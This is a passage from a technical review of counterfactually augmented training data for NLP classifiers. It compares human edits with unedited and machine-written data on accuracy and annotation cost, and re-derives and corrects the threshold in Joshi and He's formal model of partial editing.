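The CAD set has about twice as many distinct 4-grams as the seeds, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this variety may be why it does better than the seeds on MNLI. But the CAD set is five times the size, so each edit adds only about three new 4-grams, compared with about 13 per seed. Changing one word in the middle of a sentence creates at most four new 4-grams, so three is roughly what a minimal edit should produce.

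The counts can't establish that variety caused the improvement, because the CAD set is also much larger than the seed set. The two sets of 8,300 pairs allow a cleaner comparison. The unedited pairs contain 42% more distinct 4-grams than CAD but have no clear advantage on MNLI. Perhaps extra variety of wording no longer helps at this scale, or perhaps the model learns something from each edit that makes up for the lost variety, which would favour CAD. An experiment could test this by training on 8,300 unedited pairs with wording repetitive enough that they contained only 42,500 distinct 4-grams, as CAD does, and measuring how far accuracy fell.

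Phrase counts are also a poor measure of the variety that probably matters most, which is variety in the reasons for a contradiction. Changing "eating" to "drinking" and changing "two children" to "three children" each add a handful of 4-grams, but they create contradictions for different reasons. A thousand verb edits could add thousands of new phrases without giving the model a single example of a contradiction based on number.

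### How the result changes with the amount of data

Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on growing amounts of CAD and on equal amounts of unedited data. When they trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, CAD did better only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, performance with CAD leveled off and the unedited data did better. In a related experiment with 1,400 examples (700 seeds and one edit of each), CAD beat the same number of unedited pairs. Joshi and He note that this doesn't contradict the tie that Huang and colleagues found, since they had trained their own models on only a fraction of the CAD set.

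Their explanation is that new pairs keep introducing new causal features as a dataset grows, while editors keep making the same few kinds of change. The curve would flatten if this were true, but it would also flatten if the later edits had more labelling errors, or if the model learned less from four rewrites of one seed than from four new pairs. Joshi and He tested the explanation more directly by varying the kinds of edit.

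For yes/no questions, Joshi and He trained on BoolQ and tested on MultiRC. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall, because MultiRC has unequal numbers of yes and no answers. At about 1,000 examples, counterfactually augmented data (CAD) and unedited questions gave similar scores. As they added more CAD, the score fell. Redundant training data would normally leave a score flat, so the decline suggests that the model learned something that holds for the edited questions but fails on MultiRC. Joshi and He suspect that it overfitted to a few kinds of edit, but what it learned can't be determined from the BoolQ curve alone.

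The threshold of 2,000 examples doesn't apply to film reviews, where Kaushik and colleagues found gains with 3,400. The two counts aren't really comparable, because a review is many times longer than a sentence pair.

### Whether the sentiment gains survive

Several groups have since trained models on the human-edited reviews. *PairCFR* covers both sentiment and inference, with ten runs per model. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) ran an equal-size comparison on tweets in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* Schmaltz (2019) also ran an equal-size comparison in *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, and a later revision of that paper covers the edited reviews.

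The main results in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* compare CAD with the seeds alone. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) and *CORE* (2022) use the human edits mainly as a comparison for machine-written ones, and also add the edits to the baseline's training data.

The table gives accuracy without the edits and then with them. SST-2 consists of single sentences from film reviews, so it is a new source on the same subject. The figures from Sen and colleagues are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for positive and negative tweets.

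| Retest | Model | Baseline the same size? | Amazon | Yelp | Tweets | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PairCFR* | BERT | Yes | 86.4 → 86.4 | 91.0 → 89.9 | 81.7 → 83.3 | 82.6 → 85.7 |
| | RoBERTa | Yes | 87.1 → 88.5 | 94.0 → 92.2 | 81.4 → 83.4 | 86.0 → 86.5 |
| | Sentence-BERT | Yes | 80.7 → 83.9 | 89.7 → 87.9 | 84.0 → 85.9 | 82.0 → 82.8 |
| Sen and colleagues | BERT | Yes | – | – | 83 → 85 | – |
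| | Logistic regression | Yes | – | – | 58 → 74 | – |
| Schmaltz | BERT-large, frozen | Yes | – | – | 77.8 → 64.2 | – |
| | BERT-base, frozen | Yes | – | – | 75.7 → 73.5 | – |
| *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* | LSTM | No, half the size | 61.7 → 71.6 | 62.3 → 74.7 | – | 64.5 → 65.6 |
| | BERT | No, half the size | 88.0 → 90.0 | 85.5 → 90.6 | – | 82.8 → 84.7 |
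| | RoBERTa | No, half the size | 91.5 → 94.3 | 93.0 → 94.9 | – | 86.4 → 85.5 |
| *NeuroCounterfactuals* | RoBERTa | No, half the size | 90.4 → 92.0 | 94.7 → 93.9 | 77.9 → 81.3 | 90.3 → 89.7 |
| *CORE* | DeBERTa | No, 1,700 fewer | – | 90.0 → 91.3 | 75.3 → 75.8 | 84.6 → 88.2 |

The unmatched rows mostly favour CAD, as additive comparisons tend to. Among the matched rows, those from *PairCFR* are the most informative, because they cover four test sets and average ten runs. Averaged over the four sets, CAD adds 0.9 points for BERT, 0.5 for RoBERTa and 1.1 for Sentence-BERT. On Yelp, all three models lose one to two points, which is more than run-to-run variation would explain. They lose a similar amount on IMDb itself. *PairCFR* suggests that Yelp reviews resemble the film reviews more closely than the other test sets do. If so, some of the cues that CAD suppresses may still have been useful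 on Yelp.

These gains are far below those in the follow-up study by Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, and BERT shows why:

| Test source | Unedited reviews: 2020 → *PairCFR* | CAD: 2020 → *PairCFR* |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.0 → 86.4 | 83.3 → 86.4 |
| Twitter | 72.6 → 81.7 | 82.8 → 83.3 |
| Yelp | 84.3 → 91.0 | 86.6 → 89.9 |

Between the two studies, the baseline improved by six to nine points, while CAD improved by at most about three. *PairCFR* tuned the learning rate and allowed up to 20 passes through the data, which may have helped its baseline learn more from unedited reviews than the 2020 baseline did. The test samples may also differ, so tuning may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a large part of CAD's 2020 advantage seems to have depended on a weak baseline.

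Simpler models gain more from CAD. In the test by Sen and colleagues, CAD adds two points for BERT and 16 for logistic regression, a bag-of-words classifier, as expected from the word-count argument.

The large loss comes from Schmaltz, who left BERT's weights unchanged and trained a small network on top of them. CAD cut accuracy on tweets by 13.6 points. Schmaltz speculates that the network depended on the exact words that editors inserted or removed, few of which appear in tweets with the same capitalisation. A version that ignores capitals lost only 2.2 points, which fits this explanation, but it also used a smaller BERT, so capitalisation may not account for the smaller loss. Schmaltz gives one accuracy per training set and doesn't report how much it varies between training runs.

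### Edits on top of a large set of reviews

The original experiments did not settle whether training on all of IMDb's free reviews would work better than using the edits. For tweets, extra film reviews were a poor substitute. When Schmaltz increased the training set from 3,400 unedited reviews to 19,000, accuracy on tweets fell from 77.8% to 72.0% with the larger BERT and from 75.7% to 68.5% with the smaller one. Adding the 1,700 edits to the 19,000 reviews lowered accuracy by a further 5.1 points with the larger BERT but raised it by 4.1 points with the smaller one.

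The results in *CORE* are steadier. *CORE* added the same 1,700 edits to the full IMDb training set, which raised scores by half a point on tweets, 1.3 points on Yelp and 3.6 on SST-2. For a comparison at equal size, it also tested adding 1,700 Amazon film reviews instead of the edits. Scores with the edits were higher by 6 points on tweets, 7 on Yelp and 15 on SST-2.

Compared with adding nothing, adding the Amazon reviews lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 73.2% on SST-2 and from 90.0% to 84.5% on Yelp, so CAD's win over them is less decisive than it looks. It is strange that 7% more genuine film reviews did so much harm, and the experimenters may have made a mistake in sampling or labelling them. Another 1,700 reviews from IMDb would have been a better control.

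Some more recent augmentation work uses no human edits. *Macro* (2026), for example, adds machine-written edits to the original training data, so it provides no evidence about how useful human edits are at equal dataset size.

### Why sentiment and inference might differ

Part of the difference may come from the datasets' design. The sentiment CAD has one edit per seed, so half of its reviews are independent of one another, while the inference CAD has four edits per seed, so only a fifth of its sentence pairs are independent. A baseline of the same size therefore has twice as many independent texts as CAD in the sentiment test and five times as many in the inference test. CAD did better on inference when Joshi and He used one edit per seed, which may be relevant, but they also used far fewer examples. None of these experiments varies the number of edits per seed while holding the total size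 fixed under ordinary training.

Another possible reason is vocabulary. Editors put general-purpose sentiment words into reviews, but inference has no equivalent, because a word like "drinking" can contradict one premise and follow from another. Schmaltz tested part of this idea by training on 1,700 edited reviews and the originals of 1,700 different reviews, which keeps the editors' wording but breaks up the pairs. On the edited test reviews, accuracy was 88.7% with originals only, 96.5% with true pairs and 95.7% with the mismatched mixture. Schmaltz concludes that most of the gain on edited reviews comes from their distinctive language.

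The experiment shows that a model hardly needs the exact pairs, but it doesn't rule out the original explanation that CAD cancels spurious correlations, because the mismatched mixture cancels them too. In the invented "horror" counts, mixing equal numbers of originals and edits lowers the negative share to about 50%, whichever originals one chooses.

A larger version of the test separates the two explanations better. Schmaltz replaced 1,700 of the 19,000 originals with their edits, which would only lower the "horror" figure from 70% to about 66%. Accuracy on tweets still rose from 72.0% to 76.5% with the larger BERT and from 68.5% to 76.9% with the smaller. This favours the vocabulary explanation. But when he kept those 1,700 originals in the training set alongside their edits, accuracy was 66.9% with the larger model and 72.6% with the smaller. Accuracy shouldn't differ by four to ten points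 between training sets that share more than nine-tenths of their reviews, so chance may account for much of the pattern.

*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* offers a different explanation: sentiment depends on relatively few causal features, so editors change most of them, whereas inference depends on many. This is plausible, but the paper supports it only with intuition and its fit with earlier results. Joshi and He's tests of different kinds of edit provide evidence about coverage within inference and within question answering, but they didn't include sentiment. Two editors of the same review mostly changed different parts of it, so the explanation also requires that editors changed the features missed in one review when they edited others.

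The choice of test corpus could also affect the results. A film-review classifier that relies on the word "horror" probably gains little from it on Amazon reviews, so it should lose little accuracy there when it stops using the word. SNLI and MNLI are more alike, and the crowdworkers who wrote their hypotheses may have left similar cues in both. A model that stops using those cues would then lose accuracy on both, which could hide a real improvement in its reasoning. These experiments don't test that possibility. Testing it would require an inference corpus whose hypotheses were not written to fit a requested label.

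## Comparisons at equal annotation cost

Khashabi and colleagues found that, for the same money, training on human-edited yes/no questions worked better than training on new ones when an edit cost at most 60% as much as a new question. When the two cost the same, edits had no general advantage. Most of the later disagreement has been about how much edits cost. Estimates for a human edit range from a third of the cost of a new example to several times the cost of one, and language models can now produce either kind for pennies.

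### Growing 17,000 questions from 4,000

Khashabi and colleagues took about 4,000 seed questions from BoolQ. They showed crowdworkers a question, its paragraph and the correct answer, and asked them to flip the answer by adding or removing at most four terms. One seed question is whether there will be a season 4 of *Da Vinci's Demons*, and the answer is no. The answer becomes yes if the question is changed to whether there was a season 3, or whether there will be no season 4. Workers edited the "yes" questions and the "no" questions in separate phases, because pilot runs had shown that people use different strategies for the two.

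A RoBERTa model already trained on BoolQ then answered each edited question. Workers were to keep producing versions until the model had low confidence in the correct answer, even if it still chose that answer. This rule was meant to encourage more interesting edits, but it also made the finished questions harder than usual for RoBERTa trained on BoolQ. A low score for that model on these questions is therefore partly a result of how they were collected.

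Workers checked the questions in two rounds. First, three workers answered each question with "yes", "no" or "cannot be inferred", seeing all the versions for a paragraph together. The researchers dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most workers thought unanswerable. Workers then answered each remaining question by itself, to make sure it didn't depend on the others. The final dataset has 17,323 questions in 4,064 clusters, where a cluster is a seed question with its edits. The average cluster has 4.3 questions, but half the clusters have three or fewer.

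### What a fixed budget buys

The budget formula b = (1 + (c − 1)r) × C, with r the price of an edit relative to that of a new question, also gives the number of questions that a budget buys. C clusters of c questions contain N = cC questions, so

N = cb / (1 + (c − 1)r).

Khashabi and colleagues set b at 1,500 and compared clusters of four with single questions. The budget always buys 1,500 single questions, but the yield from clusters depends on r:

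| Cost ratio r | Cost of a cluster of four | Clusters | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 375 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 536 | 2,143 |
| 0.33 | 2.0 | 750 | about 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1,154 | 4,615 |

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on five random samples for each setting. They tested it on 339 expert edits of BoolQ questions from the contrast-set project, 260 unedited yes/no questions from MultiRC, and the original BoolQ test set.

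At r = 1, clusters had no general advantage. In a separate experiment with 3,700 questions, increasing the cluster size from one to four made no difference on two of the three tests. Khashabi and colleagues call these results "competitive", while Huang and colleagues describe them as similar or worse.

When an edit cost at most 60% as much as a new question, clusters did better. The paper's introduction reports gains of 9% on the expert edits and 4.5% on MultiRC at a cost ratio of 0.6, apparently in percentage points. The caption to the plotted results gives 3 to 5 points at the same ratio, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. At a ratio of 0.33, the text gives gains of about 10 points on the expert edits and 5 on MultiRC. On MultiRC, 4.5 points is about 12 questions out of 260, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

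The baseline may also have included edited questions, because the researchers drew at most one question from each cluster and the paper doesn't say that they always drew the seed. If it did, the experiment compared many versions of a few questions with one version of many questions, which differs slightly from comparing edited with unedited text.

The formula gives a rough rule. If an edit is worth v new examples to the classifier, a cluster is worth 1 + (c − 1)v and costs 1 + (c − 1)r, so editing is the better use of the budget whenever v is greater than r. When edited and new data perform equally well at equal dataset size, v is about 1, and any discount on edits is enough to favor editing. In practice v must fall as clusters grow, since the tenth version of a question can't add as much as the first.

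### The full-size comparison

The appendix to the same paper reports accuracy for RoBERTa trained on complete datasets. The clustered training set has 9,727 questions and BoolQ's own has 9,427, so the first two rows below compare training sets of nearly equal size.

| Training questions | MultiRC | Original BoolQ | Crowd edits | Expert edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 70.3 | 86.1 | 68.7 | 71.1 |
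| Clusters | 76.5 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 69.3 |
| Both | 78.8 | 85.5 | 81.1 | 76.4 |

Training on clusters raises the score on MultiRC by 6.2 points but lowers the score on BoolQ itself by 7.5. One likely reason for the loss is that the clustered training questions come from only 2,408 seeds, so they cover far fewer different paragraphs. The result on the expert edits is more surprising. Clusters gained most on that test in the small-budget experiment, but here they score slightly lower than BoolQ, by about six questions out of 339. Any robustness the clusters gave at a budget of 1,500 had disappeared at this size, at least when BoolQ's other questions were not included in the training data.

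The MultiRC gain is hard to reconcile with the results of Joshi and He, whose scores on MultiRC fell as they added edited questions. They measured F1 while Khashabi and colleagues measured accuracy, but that difference seems unlikely to explain opposite trends. Because the evidence is so mixed, I would put v for yes/no questions fairly close to 1.

### How much an edit costs

Khashabi and colleagues calculated r as 0.33 by dividing the $0.20 they paid per edited question by an assumed $0.60 per original question. They didn't know what BoolQ's questions had cost, so they used $0.60 as a typical price for writing one. But BoolQ's questions came from people's Google searches, and the paid work was finding and checking answers. If that work cost $0.30 a question, r would be 0.67, above the range where the experiment found a benefit. The researchers acknowledge that their assumption may not hold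 when questions already exist.

The assumption that edited and new examples cost the same is far from true for film reviews. IMDb reviewers include star ratings with their reviews, so a new labelled review is practically free, while Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each edited review.

Critics of CAD usually put r at about 1 for natural language inference, citing *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020). The study compared five ways of collecting sentence pairs, with 8,500 training pairs for each. In the baseline method, annotators read a premise from Wikipedia and wrote three hypotheses in empty boxes, one per label. Two other methods filled the boxes in advance, either with a copy of the premise (EditPremise) or with a similar sentence from elsewhere (EditOther), and annotators could edit or delete this text.

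Bowman and colleagues expected the pre-filled text to save time, but annotators took three to four minutes per prompt under every method. The 19 annotators were professionals, and many worked on several methods in turn, so they had more practice and feedback by the time they reached the editing tasks.

Unlike CAD annotators, these annotators had no labelled pair to start from, no label to flip, and no requirement to keep their changes minimal. The study shows that starting from existing text doesn't speed up the writing of hypotheses, but it didn't measure how long it takes to flip the label of an existing pair.

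The available timings suggest that flipping a label may be slower. Three to four minutes for three pairs is 60 to 80 seconds per pair, whereas workers in Kaushik and colleagues' pilot runs took about four minutes per edited sentence. These figures would put r between 3 and 4. That estimate is unreliable because crowdworkers new to a task and trained professionals aren't closely comparable, but the timings don't support the idea that inference edits are quick to make.

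Huang and colleagues' negative verdict on crowdsourced training edits depends on how much an edit costs relative to a new pair. They found that edits and new pairs performed equally well in training sets of the same size, and they assumed that both take similar amounts of time to produce. If an edit actually cost a third as much as a new pair, the same result would favor editing.

Bowman and colleagues also measured how useful their data were for training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and XLNet-large, a pretrained model with a different design, on each set of pairs, and then again on the eight language tasks of the SuperGLUE benchmark. The first two columns of the table show RoBERTa's accuracy on inference, and the last two show average SuperGLUE scores.

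| Collection method | Own test pairs, hypothesis only | MNLI | SuperGLUE, RoBERTa | SuperGLUE, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty boxes | 57.9 | 81.5 | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| EditPremise | 40.4 | 79.8 | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| EditOther | 45.1 | 82.6 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| No inference data | – | – | 67.3 | 62.7 |

Editing made it much harder to guess the label from the hypothesis alone. EditPremise also largely removed the link between negation and contradiction, which the CAD edits had strengthened. But the data from empty boxes transferred best to other tasks with both models. For RoBERTa, the margin is less impressive than it looks, because the biggest differences are on very small tasks. On one of these, the Winograd Schema Challenge, RoBERTa scored 76.9% after training on pairs from empty boxes and 65.4% after EditPremise, while XLNet scored a point higher with EditPremise. Even so, edits that take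 as long to make and transfer no better are a poor choice for training models to transfer to other tasks, even if they contain fewer artifacts.

### Paying people only for labels

It is cheaper to have a machine write the edits and pay people to label them. For *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 to rewrite sentences in eight ways, such as negating them or changing a quantity. Workers saw an original with its label, labelled three rewrites and rejected any that weren't fluent. The researchers estimate that this takes about 70% less effort than writing edits by hand. If a handwritten edit costs as much as a new example, r would fall to about 0.3.

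The rewrites also improved results on some test sets when the training sets were the same size. Wu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 4,000 film-review sentences plus 2,000 labelled rewrites, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 6,000 ordinary sentences. The rewrites added 1.8 and 1.6 points on two sets of tweets and made almost no difference on Yelp or IMDb. The benefit could disappear when there were as many rewrites as originals, which is the proportion in the film-review CAD.

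Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, also tried to avoid most of the labelling cost. They used Polyjuice to generate 1,000 edits of film-review sentences and had people label only 100. They trained a second classifier on those 100 to predict an edit's label from the original sentence, its label, the edited sentence and the main classifier's predictions for both sentences. They used this second classifier to label the other 900, and generated further edits of the kind for which its predictions were least certain.

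Training RoBERTa on the resulting 1,000 edits reduced its error rate from 15.7% to 10.4% on Yelp, from 20.0% to 12.9% on Amazon and from 15.2% to 11.9% on tweets. Each reduced rate is within 1.2 points of the error rate of a RoBERTa model trained on text from the same source. Letting the main classifier label the edits by itself produced no such improvement, so the 100 human labels were important to the result.

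On held-out edits from Polyjuice, the method did about as well as 1,000 human labels. The tests on other sources don't include a fully hand-labelled set, so we can't tell from them whether the method matches hand labelling there. They also lack a baseline with 1,000 more ordinary sentences, so they are additive comparisons.

Another result in the paper bears more directly on cost, because most of the improvement on held-out edits came from the first 100 hand-labelled edits. Without any edits in training, error rates on the eight kinds of held-out edit were between 17% and 21%. Training on just those 100 edits lowered them to between 3% and 7%, and the full method lowered them to about 2% or less.

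The variety of edits was harder to reduce than the number of labels. When Balashankar and colleagues hid one kind of edit from the labelling classifier, the main classifier's error on that kind stayed below 3%. When they also removed it from the main classifier's training data, the error rose to between 5% and 13%. Labels were not the main expense either, since 900 fewer would save $135 at the $0.15 per check that Kaushik and colleagues paid.

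### Machine text at a cent apiece

In late 2022, *Unnatural Instructions* estimated that a machine-written training example cost one or two cents and assumed that a human-written one cost $0.50. On one of its tests, models trained on machine-written data did worse than models trained on human-written data when the datasets were the same size, but better when the datasets cost the same.

Annotation prices in 2026 vary more with the model than with the task. For hate speech on TikTok, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports $0.083 per human label and $0.001 per GPT-5.2 label. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates at most $0.0025 per example for a self-hosted model but about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, close to the cost of its crowdworkers. Counterfactuals are also cheap to generate. The pipeline in *Learning More from Less* (2026) produced 10,000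 counterfactual pairs of charts for about $427, or $0.04 per pair, although about 8% of the generated charts failed to render.

None of these studies compares human edits with machine text on a fixed budget. The nearest evidence comes from Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, who trained chat models on pairs of responses with the better one marked. They put the cost at $1.30 per human pair and one to two cents per machine pair. At every budget up to $1,000, machine data did at least as well as human data. The benefit of machine data levelled off after a few hundred dollars, and at $13,000 human data overtook it on general helpfulness for two of three models, though human data never caught up on summarisation.

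The value of a human edit depends on how many machine examples it can replace. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) estimated this number for ordinary human examples by fitting a curve to accuracy as machine data grew. On WANLI, an inference dataset, 200 human examples could replace about 17,000 machine-written ones, or 85 each. Human writing would then be worth buying at 60 times the machine price, but not at the 130 times that Banerjee and colleagues calculate for helpfulness data. On FEVER, the median estimate was only 237 machine examples for the same 200, so human writing would be worth buying only if it cost no more than about 1.2 times as much as machine text. GPT-3.5 generated the machine examples, and a better generator would probably lower these figures.

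Cheap generation also weakens the original reason for expecting edits to be good value. A person may save time by editing a question instead of writing one, but a language model can write a new question for about the same price as an edit, so r returns to near 1. Where real text is plentiful, having a model label more of it may be cheaper still.

Edits may help most when labelled examples are scarce. In *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning*, Gebreegziabher, Ai and colleagues (2024) added machine-written counterfactuals to small sets of labelled examples. With fewer than 70 labels, this achieved up to twice the performance of other selection methods. The advantage shrank as the number of labels grew. The experiments cost about $400 in OpenAI fees, and the price of GPT-4o, the model they used, later fell by 79%.

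## Formal models of what happens when only some causal features are edited

In the follow-up to their first experiments, Kaushik and colleagues modelled an edit as a causal intervention. In their linear Gaussian model, a hidden common cause, such as a studio's budget, influences both a causal feature and a spurious one, and only the causal feature affects the label. If the causal feature is measured perfectly, least-squares regression gives the spurious feature no weight. If the measurement is noisy, the spurious feature gets some weight because it carries information about the causal feature that the measurement has lost. When an editor sets the causal feature by hand, once for each label, that feature no longer depends on the common cause, and regression relies on it alone even when the measurement is noisy. To test whether edited words behave like causal features, the researchers replaced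 either the words editors had changed or the words they had left alone with random words, then trained classifiers on the result. Replacing the changed words lowered accuracy on Yelp by 28.7 points for an SVM and 31.4 for BERT, while replacing the unchanged words raised it by 1.5 points for the SVM and lowered it by 13.6 for BERT.

That model has only one causal feature, so an editor can't miss any. Joshi and He built a similar model with several causal features and used it to study what happens to those that editors don't change.

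### Training without edits

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each text is a list of numbers, split into causal features x_r (the r is for "robust") and spurious features x_s. Once the label is fixed, both follow normal distributions centred on y times a mean:

x_r | y ~ N(yμ_r, σ_r²I)  and  x_s | y ~ N(yμ_s, σ_s²I).

The identity matrix I means that, for a given label, the features vary independently. In film reviews, a causal feature might be how warmly the reviewer describes the acting, and a spurious feature might be how much of the review is about romance. Both tend to be high in positive reviews and low in negative ones, so a single dataset is not enough to tell which feature is causal.

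The classifier predicts y with a weighted sum of the features, w·x. Least squares picks the weights that minimise the average squared error, and with unlimited data they solve

Cov(x, x) w = Cov(x, y).

The right-hand side is just μ = (μ_r, μ_s), the list of all the means. When every variance is 1, Cov(x, x) equals I + μμᵀ. The μμᵀ part is there because all the features follow the label and so tend to rise and fall together. The solution is

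ŵ = μ / (1 + ‖μ‖²),

where ‖μ‖² is the sum of the squared means. Joshi and He set both ‖μ_r‖ and ‖μ_s‖ to 1, which makes ŵ equal to μ/3. The classifier therefore relies on spurious features exactly as much as on causal ones. With access to the causal features only, least squares would instead give the invariant weights, w_inv = (μ_r/2, 0).

### Editing every causal feature

An edit shifts the text's features and reverses its label. The ideal edit leaves the non-causal features, x_s, unchanged and moves the causal features from the average for the old label, yμ_r, to the average for the new one, −yμ_r. This shifts them by −2μ_r for a positive text and +2μ_r for a negative one.

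(Joshi and He present this shift as the one that maximises the expected log-probability of the new label. As printed, that expression has no maximum, since pushing a text further towards the other class always raises it. Maximising the likelihood of the edited text given its new label does produce −2μ_r, so nothing later in the argument depends on the slip.)

An edit turns a positive review that talks about romance into a negative one that talks about romance just as much. In a dataset with equal numbers of originals and edits, the covariance of the spurious features with the label is therefore the average of μ_s and −μ_s, which is 0. Their covariance with the causal features cancels in the same way, so the equations for the two groups of features separate, and the solution is (μ_r/2, 0), which is w_inv. The editors didn't have to identify the spurious features, only leave them unchanged,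 as they did with "horror" in the earlier word counts.

### Editing only some of them

Suppose instead that editors always rewrite a review's comments about the plot and never those about the acting. The edited causal features are x_r1 and the unedited ones are x_r2. The table gives each group's covariance with the label.

| Features | Originals | Edits | Joined set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited causal, x_r1 | μ_r1 | μ_r1 | μ_r1 |
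| Unedited causal, x_r2 | μ_r2 | −μ_r2 | 0 |
| Spurious, x_s | μ_s | −μ_s | 0 |

The unedited causal features and the spurious features have identical patterns. Regression has nothing to tell them apart by, and gives both a weight of zero:

w_inc = (μ_r1 / (1 + p), 0, 0),  with p = ‖μ_r1‖².

Because ‖μ_r‖² is 1, p is the share of the causal signal that editors change. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* derives the same pattern of weights with a different method, Fisher's linear discriminant, which finds the direction that best separates two classes relative to the spread within each. The paper calls the effect "myopia".

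Partial editing stops the classifier from using the spurious features, but also from using real evidence about the acting. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on p.

### Proposition 1 and its threshold

To compare the two classifiers, Joshi and He imagine a test source where the causal features behave as before and the spurious features are pure noise, with mean 0 and variance 1. They define a classifier's error as the average squared gap between its score and the invariant classifier's:

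ℓ(w) = E[(w_inv·x − w·x)²].

Proposition 1 says that if all variances are 1 and ‖μ_r‖ = ‖μ_s‖ = 1, then incomplete edits give a larger error than no edits whenever

p < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767.

Under the paper's stated assumptions, CAD helps only if editors cover more than half of the causal signal. The paper puts this threshold at three-quarters because of an algebraic mistake in the proof in its appendix.

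The appendix's result for the classifier trained without edits is correct. That classifier's weights differ from the invariant ones by μ_r/6 on the causal features and μ_s/3 on the spurious ones. In the test data, μ_r·x_r has variance 2 (1 from noise and 1 from the label) and μ_s·x_s has variance 1, so the error is 2/36 + 1/9 = 1/6.

For incomplete edits, multiplying out the square gives

ℓ(w_inc) = 1/2 + p/(1 + p) − E[(μ_r·x_r)(μ_r1·x_r1)]/(1 + p).

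The appendix evaluates the last term as p. To get that, it sets the covariance between the edited and unedited causal features to zero. Those features are independent once the label is fixed, but across positive and negative texts together they are correlated, because both follow the label. Their covariance is μ_r2μ_r1ᵀ. Including it makes the last term 2p/(1 + p), and then

ℓ(w_inc) = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

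This equals 1/6 at p = 1/2. A different interpretation of the test data can't explain the difference, because the 1/2 at the start of the same sum already includes the covariance that the last term omits.

The table compares the two formulas and gives classification accuracy on the same test data. Accuracy is Φ(√p) with incomplete edits and Φ(1/√2) without edits, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

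| Training data | Error, published formula | Error, corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.17 | 0.17 | 76.0% |
| Edits, p = 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 70.8% |
| Edits, p = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 76.0% |
| Edits, p = 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 78.1% |
| Edits, p = 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 81.4% |
| Edits, p = 1 | 0 | 0 | 84.1% |

At p = 0.3, incomplete edits raise the error from 0.17 to 0.27, and at p = 0.8 they lower it to 0.06. At p = 0.6, the published proposition predicts that editing raises the error, but editing lowers it.

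The classifiers' ranking by accuracy also switches at p = 1/2, as does their ranking in the Fisher analysis. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* measures the cosine of the angle between a classifier's weights and the invariant weights. With Joshi and He's numbers, its formulas give a cosine of √p for the classifier trained with edits and 1/√2 for the one trained without. The paper doesn't put numbers into the formulas, and concludes only that either classifier could be better.

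Joshi and He's main point still holds after the correction. Editing a small enough part of the causal signal makes the classifier worse than leaving the data alone. But editors need to cover only half the signal to match the results from unedited data, rather than the three-quarters in the published version, so the corrected model supports a considerably less pessimistic view of CAD.

### If spurious features still work in the test data

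The threshold also depends on the spurious features becoming useless at test time. Kaushik and colleagues point out that this need not happen, since a link between genre and sentiment learned from book reviews may fail for kitchen appliances but still hold for audiobooks.

If the spurious features keep a fraction q of their original mean in the new source, the classifier trained without edits has accuracy Φ((1 + q)/√2). When q exceeds √2 − 1 (about 0.41), this classifier is more accurate than even one trained on complete edits. On data from the original source, where q is 1, the classifier trained without edits has 92.1% accuracy and the one trained on complete edits has 84.1%.

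This drop in performance comes from ignoring spurious features at all, and better coverage by editors wouldn't remove it. It fits the losses that CAD caused on ordinary SNLI pairs, and might explain some of the weak results on MNLI if q is high there, although nobody has measured it.

### If editors change different things

In the model, every editor changes the same features in every example, but real editors do not, as Kaushik and colleagues found when they had two workers edit each film review.

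The result depends heavily on whether all the edits change the same causal features. Suppose a causal signal has two equal halves, say plot and acting. If every edit changes the plot, p is 1/2 and editing achieves nothing, with an error of 1/6. If half the edits change the plot and the other half change the acting, the error falls to 1/22, or about 0.05, and accuracy rises from 76.0% to 83.4%, close to the invariant classifier's 84.1%. Each edit still changes only half the signal, but comments on the acting now point to the right label in all the originals and half the edits, which is three-quarters of the combined set, while a spurious feature does so in only half.

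Dividing the signal into more parts reduces this benefit but does not remove it. With unlimited data, accuracy stays above 81.4% for any number of equal parts, each changed in an equal share of the edits. With ten parts, however, each part indicates the right label in only 55% of the joined set, and a few thousand noisy examples may not be enough to detect so weak a link. The assumptions of identical editors and unlimited data therefore bias the model in opposite directions.

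Real editing must fall somewhere between one fixed subset of features and an even rotation, because workers share habits. Gardner and colleagues argue that adding more annotators averages out individual quirks, but not habits that come from shared instructions, common word frequencies or social biases. Two workers who change different parts of a review may still be changing the same kind of feature, for example by replacing "bad" with "great" in different sentences.

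*Competency Problems*, where Gardner and colleagues make that argument, also models editing formally. In its analysis, editors can remove an existing link between a word and the label in only two ways, either by flipping the label half the time or by adding or removing that word in every edit. Gardner and colleagues dismiss the second way as impractical because editors would have to insert every missing word into every text. It resembles the complete edit (−2μ_r) in Joshi and He's model, which would be very hard to carry out for the same reason.

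### The number and size of the edits

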